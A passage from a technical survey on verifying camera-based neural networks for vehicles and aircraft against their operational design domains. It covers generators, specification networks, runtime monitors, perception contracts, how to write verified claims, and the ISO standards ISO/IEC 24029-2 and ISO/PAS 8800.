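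These guarantees apply to the generator's images, and the researchers narrowed that set by eye. They trained the generator with latent variables between −1 and 1, but saw that it often produced strange images near those limits, so they verified only the range from −0.8 to 0.8, which is 64% of the original area. They measured no significant drop in how well the generator covered the training images.

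Their method also overstates where the aircraft can go. It combines the most extreme position in a cell with the most extreme steering angle, even if the two can't occur together, and it rounds the result outwards to whole cells after every step. *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (Cai, Fan and Bak, 2024) reduced both errors by adding the aircraft's equations of motion to the combined network and chaining several time steps into one larger network. The earlier method's final region was 175% larger than the new method's.

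Cai and colleagues also analysed an emergency braking system whose generator outputs 24 times as many pixel values. Their method could prove that some starting states were safe, whereas the earlier method could not prove this for any. They narrowed the requirement from "all images with a car that is 5 meters ahead" to those that a particular generator can produce. They acknowledge that safety with the generator does not guarantee safety in the real world.

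### Using a second network as the definition

Xie and colleagues do without a generator. They train a second network, g, to recognise the category and use its output as the definition. They call g a specification network. If a car must brake for stop signs, the requirement on its driving network f is

if g(x) = "yes", then f(x) = "brake", for every x in the input space.

The verifier searches for an array for which g outputs "yes" and f does not brake. Xie and colleagues extended Marabou to handle two networks at once, and version 2.0 of VNN-LIB can now express such queries.

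Proving this requirement guarantees that g also misses every stop sign that f misses in real photographs, so f's miss rate on the road can't be higher than g's. Both networks may fail on the same signs, however, especially if they learned from the same photographs. Xie and colleagues therefore recommend training g on different data and preferably giving it a different design.

They also suggest that regulators or testing bodies could publish specification networks. Someone could then measure g's miss rate once and use the result for many driving networks. But a network good enough to be the reference could also run in the car and trigger the brakes directly, unless it is too large to run there, in which case it is probably also too large to verify.

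False alarms cause a different problem. The verifier searches the whole input space, which includes patterns of static. g may output "yes" for some of these patterns, and f would then have to brake for them too.

Xie and colleagues tested three kinds of property in 2,200 verification tasks, using tiny networks. For the first property on traffic signs, f had three layers of 12 units, g had three layers of 5, and the images were 16 × 16 pixels.

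| Property | Traffic signs | Handwritten digits |
|---|---|---|
| If g detects a class, f outputs that class | Proved for every network | Counterexamples, apart from one task that ran out of time |
| If the image resembles the training data, f classifies it with high confidence | Counterexamples in every task | Counterexamples in every task |
| Two networks give nearly the same output | Counterexamples in every task | Counterexamples in every task |

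The researchers had not trained the networks to satisfy these properties, and they think the traffic sign networks satisfied the first property because of the low resolution. That property would also hold if g never detected anything, so an engineer has to check that g recognises real signs before relying on such a proof.

For the second property, g was an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then tries to reproduce it. A large reconstruction error suggests the image is unlike the training data. The counterexamples shown for digits were far more meaningful with this condition. Without it, many were random noise, and none looked close to the original data.

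A specification network g can also define part of an ODD, as in "if g detects a roundabout". Lowering g's confidence threshold includes more images of real roundabouts, but also more images that show nothing recognizable.

### Properties of objects and scene graphs

An engineer can also use a second network to find the objects in a photograph, and then specify how each object may change. In *Deeper Notions of Correctness in Image-Based DNNs*, Toledo, Shriver and colleagues (2023) give the example that a car's steering angle should stay the same whatever the colour of another vehicle. Their program uses a segmentation network to mark the pixels that belong to an object, then recolours those pixels together and leaves the rest of the image unchanged.

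A simple version of this change mixes each marked pixel c with a colour k at strength a:

x = (1 − a) × c + a × k.

The product a × k is awkward for a verifier, so the engineer can replace it with a single variable s, where 0 ≤ s ≤ a. The constraint x = (1 − a) × c + s is then linear and has only four unknowns for a whole van: the strength a and one value of s each for red, green and blue.

Toledo and colleagues tried their program on a network that classifies faces by gender. In less than 30 minutes, they generated 8,417 properties stating that skin colour should not change the answer and another 8,417 for hair colour. At 90 minutes per image, outlining the regions by hand would have taken about 12,600 hours. They used search programs to find violations of 437 skin properties and 502 hair properties. These programs can't prove that no counterexample exists, so the other properties remain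 undecided.

The segmentation network can also make mistakes. If it misses a van's bonnet, a tester may get strange counterexamples and discard them, but a verifier could return a proof for a van whose bonnet never changes colour, and nothing in the proof would reveal the mistake. Toledo and colleagues warn that such errors would give false guarantees. Changing a car's model or removing an object is harder than recolouring it, because the surrounding pixels also have to change.

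A scene graph describes a street as a list of objects and the relations between them, such as "pedestrian on crossing" and "crossing ahead of car". *Specifying and Monitoring Safe Driving Properties with Scene Graphs* (Toledo, Woodlief and colleagues, 2023) extracts such graphs from sensor data and checks driving rules against them. A rule might forbid the car to accelerate if a pedestrian is on the crossing ahead. A graph also records which features belong together, such as a right turn and the junction where it happens. *Scene Flow Specifications* extends the method to rules about sequences of events.

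These tools monitor driving but do not prove that a network will follow the rules. An engineer could try to verify a planning network that takes the graph as its input, since a graph contains far fewer numbers than an image. This verification would not show whether the graph matches the street.

### Generated pedestrians and real ones

A proof over a generator's outputs covers only the pedestrians that the generator can produce. Suppose one pedestrian in 2,000 uses a wheelchair, and the training data consists of 10,000 photographs of one pedestrian each. About five show a wheelchair, and the generator may never produce one. A detector that misses every wheelchair user could then pass the verification. Hanspal and Lomuscio (2023), in *Efficient Verification of Neural Networks against LVM-based Specifications*, warn that if a generator can't reproduce some variation, verification may wrongly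 indicate that the network handles it.

Strictly speaking, the generator's set excludes nearly all real images, even those of ordinary scenes. The taxiing generator has four inputs, so its images form a surface of at most four dimensions in a 128-dimensional space. Sensor noise moves almost every real image off that surface, just as it moved the two-pixel camera's images off their line.

One reply is to measure how close the generator comes to real images. For each training image, Katz and colleagues used a verifier to find the nearest image the generator could produce, measured by the Euclidean distance between pixel values. This identified a poor generator that produced only images between the dashes of the centre line.

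However, they compared the generator with the simulator images it had learned from, not with photographs of a real runway. A small distance can also matter. A distance of 1 is equivalent to turning one black pixel white, but if it is spread evenly over 128 pixels, each changes by 0.088, nearly three times the 8/255 that researchers often use to attack networks.

If every real image were within a distance r of some generated image, an engineer could verify all arrays within r of the generator's outputs, and these arrays would be a true over-approximation of the real images. Katz and colleagues leave the combination of generators and noise to future work. However, no one can measure this distance for every possible image. If 3,000 new photographs are all within r, the engineer can be 95% confident that at least 99.9% of photographs from the same source are too, but photographs of wheelchair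 users may be in the remaining 0.1%.

Euclidean distance is also a poor measure for small objects. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a pedestrian 50 metres away is about 34 pixels tall and 10 wide. Erasing the pedestrian from a high-definition frame by changing each of the 1,020 colour values in those pixels by 0.3 gives a distance of about 10, while brightening the whole frame by a barely visible 0.02 gives about 50. A generator that leaves out distant pedestrians could therefore score better than one that makes images slightly too bright. If r were large enough to allow for the brightness, the verified set would include images with the pedestrian erased.

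Comparing only the part of the image around the pedestrian would be more informative, as would counting how often children, wheelchairs and umbrellas appear. Wiesbrock's model could supply the expected frequencies for the count, since it is partly intended for checking whether training data is balanced. The count can reveal a missing category if someone thought to list it.

Hanspal and Lomuscio reply by removing the image generator from the proof. They leave the network's first layers unchanged and add an invertible encoder that converts the features from those layers into latent variables. An engineer selects a range of latent values, for example between those of two photographs of the same object in different poses. The verifier then works backwards from this range through the encoder to the features, and forwards through the network's remaining layers. A separate decoder produces pictures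 of any counterexamples, but its quality does not affect the proof.

This makes verification faster, and the proof applies to every image whose code falls within the selected range. An engineer can check whether a photograph belongs to the set by encoding it. But the range may omit some real poses and include features that no real object produces. Hanspal and Lomuscio acknowledge that they can't guarantee complete coverage, so they measure it.

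None of these replies establishes that a set contains every pedestrian in an ODD. They are more convincing for a single runway with a fixed camera, where an engineer could photograph most of the variation and compare it with the generator's images. For city streets, a more realistic generator would reduce the gap but make the proof harder. Katz and colleagues already had to simplify a generator of 128-pixel images.

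Such a proof still covers more than random tests with the same generator, because it holds for every combination of the chosen parameters, including narrow ranges that sampling could miss. But if the ODD allows pedestrians, the safety case also needs tests on real photographs, with enough wheelchair users and children to estimate a failure rate for each group.

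## Checking that the input constraints match the ODD

A verifier takes its input constraint as given, so someone has to check the constraint before relying on the proof. The check requires photographs with a record of the conditions when they were taken, such as the rainfall, the MOR and the vehicle's position. Ideally, these photographs were not used to write the constraint.

### Are real images from inside the ODD inside the constraint?

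The engineer first takes photographs from inside the ODD and tests whether each one satisfies the constraint.

For the noisy two-pixel camera, the constraint included |x₂ − 4x₁| ≤ 0.05. Suppose the light level is 0.7 and the paint is slightly worn, reflecting 70% of the light instead of 80%. The photograph is then (0.14, 0.49), and x₂ − 4x₁ is −0.07. The photograph fails the test, so the engineer learns that the constraint leaves out worn paint.

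Real photographs rarely match a formula exactly, so the test needs a tolerance. *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning* (2020) gives a suitable definition, in which a set passes for an image if some member lies within a distance δ of it. To test a haze constraint, the engineer photographs a sign in clear air and again in fog, then finds the haze density at which the formula, applied to the clear photograph, comes closest to the foggy one. The test fails if that closest distance is above δ. Failures that cluster in one condition, such as dusk, show what the constraint is missing.

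The two photographs must have the same viewpoint. Ghalan and colleagues rejected a public collection of paired bad-weather and clear-weather photographs because the photographs in each pair come from separate drives, so the viewpoint changes as well as the weather.

Comparing the network's outputs on the real image and the modelled one is also useful. This comparison ruled out the standard fog formula in CARLA, and formulas for night also failed it.

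### Are images from outside the ODD outside the constraint?

A constraint that allows almost everything can easily pass the first check, so the engineer also needs photographs from just beyond each limit of the ODD.

For a sign 50 metres away, the speed-sign ODD's MOR limit of 200 metres gives a maximum haze density of 0.527. Fog with an MOR of 150 metres gives 0.632, so the constraint correctly excludes it. If the engineer applies the same maximum to a photograph taken 35 metres from the sign, the constraint wrongly admits this fog, because its density at that distance is only 0.503. The correct maximum at 35 metres is 0.408.

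If a constraint's maximum is set too high, a proof still holds for the ODD, but the verifier may return counterexamples from conditions that the ODD excludes. Attributes with no pixel-level counterpart always fail this check, but the failure matters only if the correct output depends on them, as a safe speed depends on ice.

### Is the constraint empty or trivially wide?

If X is empty, any statement about every x in X is true, so the verifier can prove any requirement. An engineer can create an empty constraint by accident. For example, if the engineer converts the two ends of "MOR from 200 metres to infinity" in order, the result is "density from 0.527 to 0", and no number is both at least 0.527 and at most 0.

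To detect an empty constraint, which no input satisfies, the engineer can ask the verifier to prove something impossible, such as that the score for "50" is greater than itself. If any input satisfies the constraint, the verifier returns a counterexample, which the engineer can look at. If it returns a proof, the constraint is empty.

Chip designers call this kind of result a vacuous pass. *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic* (2010) cites an earlier finding that typically 20% of specifications pass vacuously in the first verification runs of a new hardware design, and that such passes always point to a real problem.

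A proof can also be vacuous when the constraint isn't empty. Ghalan and colleagues measured how far each condition moves the steering away from its value in clear weather. In clear weather this difference is zero by definition, so, as they point out, their four clear-weather certificates are true but uninformative. Counting these would have raised the proof rate from 5 out of 12 to 9 out of 16.

If a constraint is far too wide, the counterexamples often look like static, as in the digit experiments by Xie and colleagues. *VeriFlow* (2024) reports counterexamples that do not resemble even badly written digits, although the classifier was highly confident about them. A uniform grey image is a quick test, because no constraint for legible signs should accept it.

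Impossible images can also falsely raise measures of test coverage. *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models* (Dola, 2021) found that three techniques for generating test images all produced many invalid ones.

### Does the dataset behind the constraint lie within the ODD?

A learned image generator, or a set of neuron values recorded on training images, matches the ODD only as closely as its data does. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) checked the training images in LARD, a collection of runway images whose designers had defined its ODD with an approach cone. Only 7,868 of the 12,212 images (about 64%) were inside the ODD.

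The researchers could check only the aircraft's position and orientation, because the records don't include the weather. The other ODD conditions, such as a fully visible runway, might exclude more images. They removed the 4,344 images outside the cone before training their own network. They also put all images of a given runway in either the training set or the validation set, because images of the same runway are so similar that a random split would have made the validation too easy.

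Data can also lie within the limits but be badly distributed. Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems*, examined 1.97 million simulated records for each of two aircraft collision-avoidance networks, which take quantities such as relative altitude as inputs rather than images. In one dataset, the relative altitudes covered 93% of their stated range, but most were within 500 feet of zero. The time to closest approach covered 375% of its stated range of 0 to 40 seconds, which put much of the data outside the ODD.

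To compare the data with the intended distribution, they used the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

D = Σ P(x) × ln(P(x)/Q(x)),

where P(x) is the intended share of the data in each interval x and Q(x) is the actual share. For example, if half the images should show dusk but only 10% do, D is 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.1) = 0.51. Stefani and colleagues treat 0.5 or more as a failure, and the altitudes scored 1.04. These thresholds are their own suggestions, and the intended distributions came from expert assumptions. A second measure rated the same altitudes "good".

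The distribution of conditions matters less for a formula-based proof than for a learned generator or an estimated failure rate, because the proof covers rare and common conditions alike.

In 2026, Rabe, in *Bidirectional Traceability between Datasets and ODDs*, proposed keeping a record that links the two in both directions. Each scenario combines the vehicle's possible movements, other road users and environmental conditions, such as at least 500 lux of light. A "support function" then gives the set of data points that show each scenario. The process has five steps:

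1. Describe the ODD in ordinary language.
2. Identify its dimensions, such as road type and weather.
3. List the permitted scenarios formally, leaving out impossible ones such as a car crossing a motorway.
4. Compare the dataset with these dimensions.
5. Remove data that no scenario needs, and collect more where a scenario has too little.

Tracing the links from the ODD to the data reveals scenarios without images, and tracing them in the other direction reveals images without a scenario, such as the 4,344 from outside the approach cone. The proposal is a doctoral research plan, and Rabe has yet to test it on the driving datasets KITTI, Cityscapes and nuScenes. It also depends on good labels. If the camera's records don't include the weather, a person or model has to judge it from the image, and the best vision-language model in the Volkswagen study recognised only 73% of ODD concepts.

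### Deriving the operating conditions from data

An engineer can also derive an ODD from the data instead of trimming the data to match an existing one. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (Christensen, Köster and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method for doing this, intended for systems whose operating conditions are too complex for experts to write down.

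Each recorded set of conditions gets a bell-shaped function αᵢ, which equals 1 at the recorded values and falls towards 0 further away. The width of the bell depends on the distance to neighbouring records. The overall affinity of a new set of conditions x is

α(x) = 1 − (1 − α₁(x)) × (1 − α₂(x)) × … × (1 − α_N(x)).

If x has an affinity of 0.5 to one record, 0.6 to another and almost 0 to the rest, its overall affinity is 1 − 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.8. The conditions count as inside the ODD if the overall affinity reaches a threshold, which the method sets using records held back for this purpose. If some records are known to be outside the ODD, the program narrows nearby bells until the affinity at each of these records is low enough.

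The method assumes that the records are labelled correctly, that future conditions arise in the same way as the recorded ones, and that the quantities vary independently near each record.

Christensen and colleagues tested the method on data from the same two kinds of collision-avoidance system, for which they already knew the ODD. They set each threshold so that it should exclude no more than 10% of future conditions like those recorded. More than 99% of the test points the method accepted were inside the known ODD, but it accepted only 59% of the points inside the ODD for the vertical system and 46% for the horizontal one. The recorded flights did not cover large parts of the ODD.

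Another test removed all data from one region. The smallest convex shape around the remaining data wrongly included 55% of test points from that region. The new method wrongly included 4%, or 0.6% when the program had information that the region was outside.

The derived ODD describes where data exists, not where the system is safe, so any unsafe conditions in the records stay inside it unless someone labels them. Christensen and colleagues don't intend the method to replace ODDs written by experts. The method also works on a few measured quantities, so an engineer would still have to translate the result into constraints on pixels.

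### Why leaving the ODD differs from looking unusual

The dataset check has a counterpart on the road, where a monitor has to decide whether to trust the network's output on each new image. Dario and colleagues distinguish three kinds of monitor:

- **An ODD monitor** checks the written conditions, usually with other sensors. In their experiment, it compared the aircraft's position and orientation with the approach cone.
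- **An out-of-distribution monitor** looks for inputs unlike the training data. Theirs measured each image's brightness, saturation, entropy (roughly, how varied the pixel values are) and number of edges, and rejected images with extreme values.
- **An out-of-model-scope monitor** looks for signs that the network is handling an input badly. Theirs recorded the values just before the network's output for correct detections, and rejected images whose values fell outside the recorded ranges.

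The three events can occur separately. If the speed-sign reader's vehicle loses its satellite position on a sunny afternoon, the vehicle has left its ODD, but the image is ordinary and the network can still read the sign correctly. If graffiti covers half of a sign, the image is unusual, but the vehicle can be inside its ODD, which doesn't exclude dirty signs. The network may also misread a clean, ordinary sign in good weather while the vehicle is inside its ODD.

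Dario and colleagues tested the monitors with a small YOLO detector on 2,212 synthetic landing images. The table gives each result as a share of all the images.

| Monitor | Errors stopped | Errors missed | Correct outputs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 20.2% | 0% |
| ODD | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% |
| Out-of-distribution | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% |
| Out-of-model-scope | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% |
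| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% |

Together, the monitors stopped nearly half the errors, but they needlessly rejected almost a third of all images, which the researchers consider too many for a safety-critical system.

Being outside the approach cone was a poor guide to whether the detector would fail. The ODD monitor rejected 20.5% of the images, and the detector was wrong on 22% of those, compared with 20% of the images inside the cone. The detector was wrong on 38% of the images that the out-of-model-scope monitor rejected.

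A second experiment added fog, blur, brightness or noise to the images and left the position data unchanged, so the ODD monitor could not react. With the strongest noise, the detector was wrong on 82% of images. The out-of-distribution monitor rejected every image, whereas the out-of-model-scope monitor stopped errors on only 5% of all images. Noise from a faulty camera makes an image unusual without taking the aircraft outside its ODD. Fog would take the aircraft outside, because this ODD requires clear weather, but the ODD monitor had no weather sensor to detect it.

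In medium fog, the out-of-distribution monitor rejected about four in five of the images that the detector handled correctly. With a medium "frosted" blur, it missed most of the detector's errors.

### Ryan and McDermid's objection

If the ODD's boundary is such a poor guide to where a network fails, it may be the wrong boundary to translate. In *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?* (2024), Ryan and McDermid argued that relying too heavily on a human-centred domain creates false confidence. People divide the world into categories such as rain, fog and junctions, whereas a network processes arrays of numbers and may divide them quite differently. People and networks may therefore have difficulty in different conditions.

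They give the example of a YOLO network that labelled street art on a building as a bus. They also cite the fatal 2018 collision in Tempe, Arizona, in which an automated test vehicle kept reclassifying a pedestrian pushing a bicycle and lost information about her path. In their view, a more detailed ODD, more edge cases and more training data will at best "plug a few more holes", possibly at a cost out of proportion to the benefit.

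They propose using the human-written domain to design the network, then studying the trained network to find the domain in which it actually works. Safety engineers would examine the gaps between the two and look for protection elsewhere in the system, such as a second sensor or a monitor. They would retrain the network only if a gap was dangerous and they had no better remedy.

Ryan and McDermid are unsure whether this is feasible. Someone would have to translate the network's domain back into terms useful for safety analysis, which is the reverse of translating an ODD into input constraints. Retraining could also move the domain's boundary, so the analysis might have to start again.

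The landing experiment supports their diagnosis, at least for one small network and one cone. It gives less support to the remedy, because the monitor based on the network's internal values missed four-fifths of the errors.

### Perception contracts

One existing method finds the physical conditions under which a network works well enough. *Refining Perception Contracts* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023) studies an aircraft that lands using a camera. A neural network finds points on the runway, and another program calculates the aircraft's position and orientation from them.

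A perception contract gives, for each true state of the aircraft, a set of estimates that the vision system may return. It must meet two conditions:

- **Conformance:** the vision system's estimate always lies in the set.
- **Correctness:** the aircraft meets its safety requirement whichever estimates in the sets it receives.

Suppose the contract allows an error of 3 metres in the sideways position. Correctness then means the aircraft stays on its approach path even if every estimate is off by up to 3 metres. An engineer can prove this from the equations of flight without analysing any images. Conformance is harder to check, and Li and colleagues measured it by sampling.

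Their algorithm starts with the full range of conditions, in this case the brightness of the ambient light and the angle of the sun. It samples images, fits a contract to the errors and calculates where the aircraft could go. If the aircraft could leave the safe region, the algorithm divides the starting positions into smaller groups, removes lighting conditions that cause large errors and tries again.

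For one set of starting positions, the algorithm found a provably correct contract after 12 rounds. All 30 simulated landings in the remaining conditions met the requirement, while 8 out of 10 in the removed conditions failed. The boundary between the two sets of conditions was irregular. With the sun at certain angles, the system worked in fairly dim light but failed in nearly normal light, because glare made the runway too bright. An expert would probably not have written that boundary into an ODD, which supports Ryan and McDermid's point.

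Of the sampled estimates, 92.4% lay within the contract, which met the researchers' target of at least 90%, but the rest broke the assumption behind the proof. A second case study, with a racing drone, reached 72.4%. The proof of correctness is rigorous, but the claim about the real vision system is statistical and applies only to conditions sampled in the same way. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025) addresses the problem of new conditions with a safety guarantee that weakens when its assumptions are likely to be invalid in a new environment.

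Imperfect conformance can leave safety violations uncorrected. Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, used contracts in reverse to correct a simulated cruise control system while it drove. Given an estimated distance to the car in front, their program finds the true distances that could have produced it and acts on the riskiest. If the true distance behind an estimate of 30 metres could be anywhere from 22 to 38 metres, the car behaves as if the gap were 22 metres. This prevented 33 of 45 safety violations and made the corrected journeys only 2.8% longer on average. Miao and colleagues suggest that the other 12 violations occurred because the contracts did not fully conform.

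### The case for a human-readable ODD

Even if engineers could recover a network's own domain exactly, other people would still need a written ODD. A driver has to know when the system may be used, an operator has to decide whether to send out a shuttle in sleet, and a regulator has to set permit conditions. None of them can apply a rule about values inside a network. Ryan and McDermid accept that a written domain works well where a human operator understands it in much the same way as the designers and can act when the system leaves it. Their objection concerns systems without such an operator.

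Defining an ODD also lets developers work out which sensors they need to detect when the system is outside it, according to a 2025 German railway specification quoted by Lefebvre Renard and colleagues.

The written limits can change in response to the network's behaviour. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025), in *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*, start with an ODD for an automated parking system in which attributes have units and limits. They then train decision trees on simulation results to produce revised limits as human-readable "if … then" rules.

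The rules are worth reading because the published example contains mistakes. For one combination of lighting, visibility and sun angle, one rule excludes all speeds above 43.79 km/h, while another allows speeds above 56.64 km/h if there is little rain. A car travelling at 60 km/h in dry weather under those conditions is therefore both inside and outside the ODD. In heavier rain, the rules allow these higher speeds when visibility is below about 2.6 kilometres but forbid them when it is better. A solver could find the speed contradiction, but a person who knows about driving is needed to notice that the visibility rule is probably reversed.

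## Writing the verified claim and its assumptions

After the verifier has returned a proof and the engineer has checked the input constraint, someone has to write down the result for an assessor. The result combines two statements:

1. For every array x in X, the network's output f(x) meets the required condition.
2. F ⊆ X, so X contains every array that the camera could produce inside the ODD.

Together they imply that the network meets the condition throughout the ODD. The verifier proves only the first, and the engineer has to support the second with measurements and argument. A good claim states the two separately, so that an assessor can accept the proof and still question the assumptions.

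### A form for the claim

The claim should begin with the exact network file, the processing between camera and network, the output condition, the definition of X, and the number of queries that the verifier proved, refuted or left undecided. It should then assign every condition in the ODD to one of these groups:

- conditions that a formula covers, with the formula and its limits
- conditions that a generator covers, with the generator's name, version and parameter ranges
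- conditions that the engineer dropped because the correct output does not depend on them
- conditions that the engineer assumes, with the device or procedure that checks each one.

A last entry lists whatever is inside the ODD but outside the proof.

The speed-sign ODD can serve as an example, with an invented network and invented results. Suppose the engineer has a generator called SignGen, a small network that draws a sign in clear air from parameters z such as viewing angle, worn paint and the position of the sun. The set X contains the images

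x = (1 − e) × SignGen(z) + s + n.

The haze density is e, and s is the light that the fog adds. The constraint 0.7e ≤ s ≤ 0.9e allows any grey haze with a brightness between 0.7 and 0.9. The last term, n, may differ for each value in the image and lies between −0.03 and 0.03. It covers sensor noise, distant rain streaks and small errors in SignGen. All values are amounts of light before the camera compresses them.

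The product of e and SignGen(z) is not linear, so the engineer divides the range of e into 64 short intervals, uses the midpoint of each interval in the product, and widens n by 0.005 to cover the resulting error. Each of the five numbers from 20 to 60 has its own set, so there are 5 × 64 = 320 queries.

| ODD condition | Treatment | Entry in the claim |
|---|---|---|
| MOR at least 200 m | Formula | e from 0 to 0.527, for uniform fog and signs at most 50 m away |
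| Light above 2,000 lux | Generator | SignGen 2.3; sun from 0° to 64° above the horizon (about the highest it gets in Britain), in any direction; clear to overcast sky |
| Rain up to 10 mm/h | Part formula, part assumption | The haze formula covers the veil and n covers distant streaks; the windscreen in front of the camera is free of drops |
| A-road | Dropped | The number on a sign does not depend on the class of road |
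| Lane at least 3.7 m wide | Dropped | The number does not depend on lane width |
| Curve radius at least 500 m | Dropped | The number does not depend on the bend; SignGen covers viewing angles up to 30°, and a 500 m bend adds about 3° at 50 m |
| Air at 4 °C or warmer | Dropped | The number does not depend on temperature; snow on the sign is a separate assumption |
| Satellite positioning | Dropped | The same images arise with and without a position |

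The assumptions need their own table, because each one can fail while the proof remains correct.

| Assumption | Check |
|---|---|
| Light, rain and MOR are within the ODD's limits | Light, rain and visibility sensors on the vehicle |
| The sign is 10 to 50 m away | Lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses |
| The windscreen in front of the camera is clear | Wiper control and a blockage detector |
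| Nothing covers the digits | Regular inspection of the route |
| X contains the real images | 3,000 new photographs from inside the ODD and the limits above, all of which lie in X |

Some of these checks are weaker than they look. A visibility sensor measures the air beside the vehicle, but the ODD limits the fog between the vehicle and the sign. A route inspection can't rule out graffiti added afterwards. A minimum sign width in pixels can't replace the lidar, because a sign 90 cm across at 75 metres looks as wide as one 60 cm across at 50 metres, and the farther sign is behind more fog than X allows.

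The 3,000 photographs give 95% confidence that fewer than 0.1% of images from the same source lie outside X. The claim about the ODD is therefore statistical, even though the claim about X is proven.

Several things remain outside the proof. The ODD allows dirty signs, electronic signs and the British "national speed limit" sign, which has no number. It also allows long stretches of road with no sign at all, where the network should not report one. The engineer has to test these cases separately or ask for a narrower ODD. The complete claim could read:

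> Network file 114 gives the printed number the highest score for every array in X (320 of 320 queries proved). X represents speed-limit signs numbered 20 to 60, 10 to 50 metres away, with nothing covering the digits, in daylight with an MOR of at least 200 metres. The attached assumptions connect X to the ODD, and the attached list gives the parts of the ODD that X leaves out.

The file number matters because retraining the network or compressing its weights to fit the car's chip, a common last step before release, produces a different function. Even with identical weights, the chip's results can differ from the verifier's because the chip rounds, while the verifier may assume exact arithmetic. The claim should state whether the proof allows for rounding.

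### The same result, badly written

Suppose the engineer instead writes, "The sign network has been formally verified for the ODD in fog and rain, up to a perturbation of 0.5."

| Words | Fault |
|---|---|
| "The sign network" | Names no file, so the claim seems to survive retraining |
| "formally verified" | Gives no output condition and no count of undecided queries |
| "for the ODD" | Hides the dropped conditions, the assumptions and the missing cases, such as dirty signs |
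| "in fog and rain" | Could mean two separate proofs, neither of which covers fog and rain together |
| "a perturbation of 0.5" | Has no physical unit and no distance |

The fourth fault is easy to make even with good constraints. If the engineer starts from clear photographs, proves one property for added fog and another for added rain, and combines the results, the verified set contains no images with both fog and rain, even though the ODD includes mornings with both.

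The fifth appears in a worked example, *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025), which takes a stop-sign detector through the whole process of building a safety case. The detector must find a stop sign in 95% of frames where one is within 80 metres. Its accuracy score must stay at 0.9 or above in fog, which is graded "none, low, med, high". The evidence is a curve, produced with the haze tool DeepCert, that stays above 0.9 up to "0.5 perturbation on haze".

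No conversion links a haze density of 0.5 to any of the four grades. Under the fog formula, that density corresponds to an MOR of 216 metres for a sign 50 metres away, but 346 metres for one 80 metres away, at the edge of the required range. The accuracy score is an average over a set of images, so the curve is test evidence rather than proof, although DeepCert can also produce proofs for single images. Hawkins suggests the findings might lead the system's designers to limit operation to "a certain level of fog", but they would need the missing conversion to set that limit in metres.

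### What ISO/IEC 24029-2 requires

The international standard on proofs about neural networks, ISO/IEC 24029-2 (*Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks — Part 2*, August 2023), defines a domain as a "set of possible inputs to a neural network characterized by attributes of the environment". For a camera inside an ODD, this domain is the feasible input set F.

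One of its examples is a domain for face recognition, in which the face must be at least 40 by 40 pixels and more than 70% of it is typically visible. The size limit is a condition on the image, but the example has no rule for converting the visibility limit, which describes the scene, into pixel values.

ISO/IEC requires clearly defined attributes and recommends limits on each of them. Without such limits, "bounded domain" means very little for images, because any finite set is bounded, including the set of all 8-bit colour images of a given size.

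A stability property concerns how far the output stays the same when the input changes. For such a property, the engineer must state the input domain, the output values and the expected property, which must hold across the whole domain, not only for the images in a test set. The claim "verified for the ODD" is incomplete because it omits the output values and the property.

ISO/IEC also distinguishes local properties from global ones. A local property concerns variations of one sample, such as all rotations of a photograph by up to 5 degrees, and the guarantee does not extend to other photographs. A global property covers all possible inputs. It is easier to write for an aircraft collision-avoidance network, whose inputs are quantities such as altitude, than for a network whose individual inputs, such as pixels, have no meaning on their own. A claim should therefore specify whether the property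 is local or global. Proofs about haze on 30 photographs are 30 local results. The SignGen proof covers many signs and views at once, but it is global only over the images SignGen can draw.

For weather and lighting, ISO/IEC recommends "relevant proxy specifications", mathematical conditions that stand in for changes in the environment. Its rules for stating a property don't include a test of whether a proxy is good. ISO/IEC's draft companion document, *Methodology for the use of statistical methods*, covers statistical evidence of robustness, the kind that the 3,000 photographs provide.

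### What ISO/PAS 8800 requires

Carmakers have a separate document for AI in vehicles, ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024). Its introduction explains that AI has too many uses, and changes too quickly, for detailed requirements on processes or products. The document sets out principles instead, and developers write an assurance argument for each project.

The network's operating conditions are called the "input space definition", and ISO limits this input space to intended inputs rather than all possible arrays. According to *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026), developers should derive the AI component's safety requirements partly from this definition. As Hawkins restates the rules, developers must refine the definition until it is "suitable for initiating the AI safety lifecycle" and report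 any case in which the component meets its requirements in only part of the input space. The list of what the speed-sign proof does not cover would serve as such a report.

Hawkins divides the input space into two parts. The semantic part is an ODD in ISO 34503 format, and the syntactic part describes the data, such as image size and resolution. The division is sensible, but the translation problem lies between the two parts. For example, the ODD may allow an MOR of 200 metres and the data format may be 32 × 32 pixels, but these don't determine how a sign in fog appears in the image. That requires a model of the camera and the air, which neither part includes.

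Judging by the table of contents, the clause on refining the input space definition is less than a page long, but developers can add their own justification. An annex to ISO's August 2024 draft gives examples of "assurance claim points", where developers give reasons to trust an assumption, an inference or a piece of evidence. The statement F ⊆ X should have an assurance claim point.

*Safety integrity framework for automated driving*, a 2025 framework, criticizes ISO/PAS 8800 for assuming that someone has already broken down the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into error rates for the AI component. It says nobody has done this for Level 3 systems. If so, an engineer may have a precise X and still not know which output condition to prove over it.

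ISO marked ISO/PAS 8800 for revision in February 2026, and on 7 October it registered the first two parts of a full international standard. *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1* will define the terms, and *Part 2* will set general requirements for any AI technology. Later parts can add requirements for specific methods such as machine learning. A separate report on applying ISO/PAS 8800 to automotive use cases, which ISO began in June 2026, could include a better fog example.

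### The aviation approach

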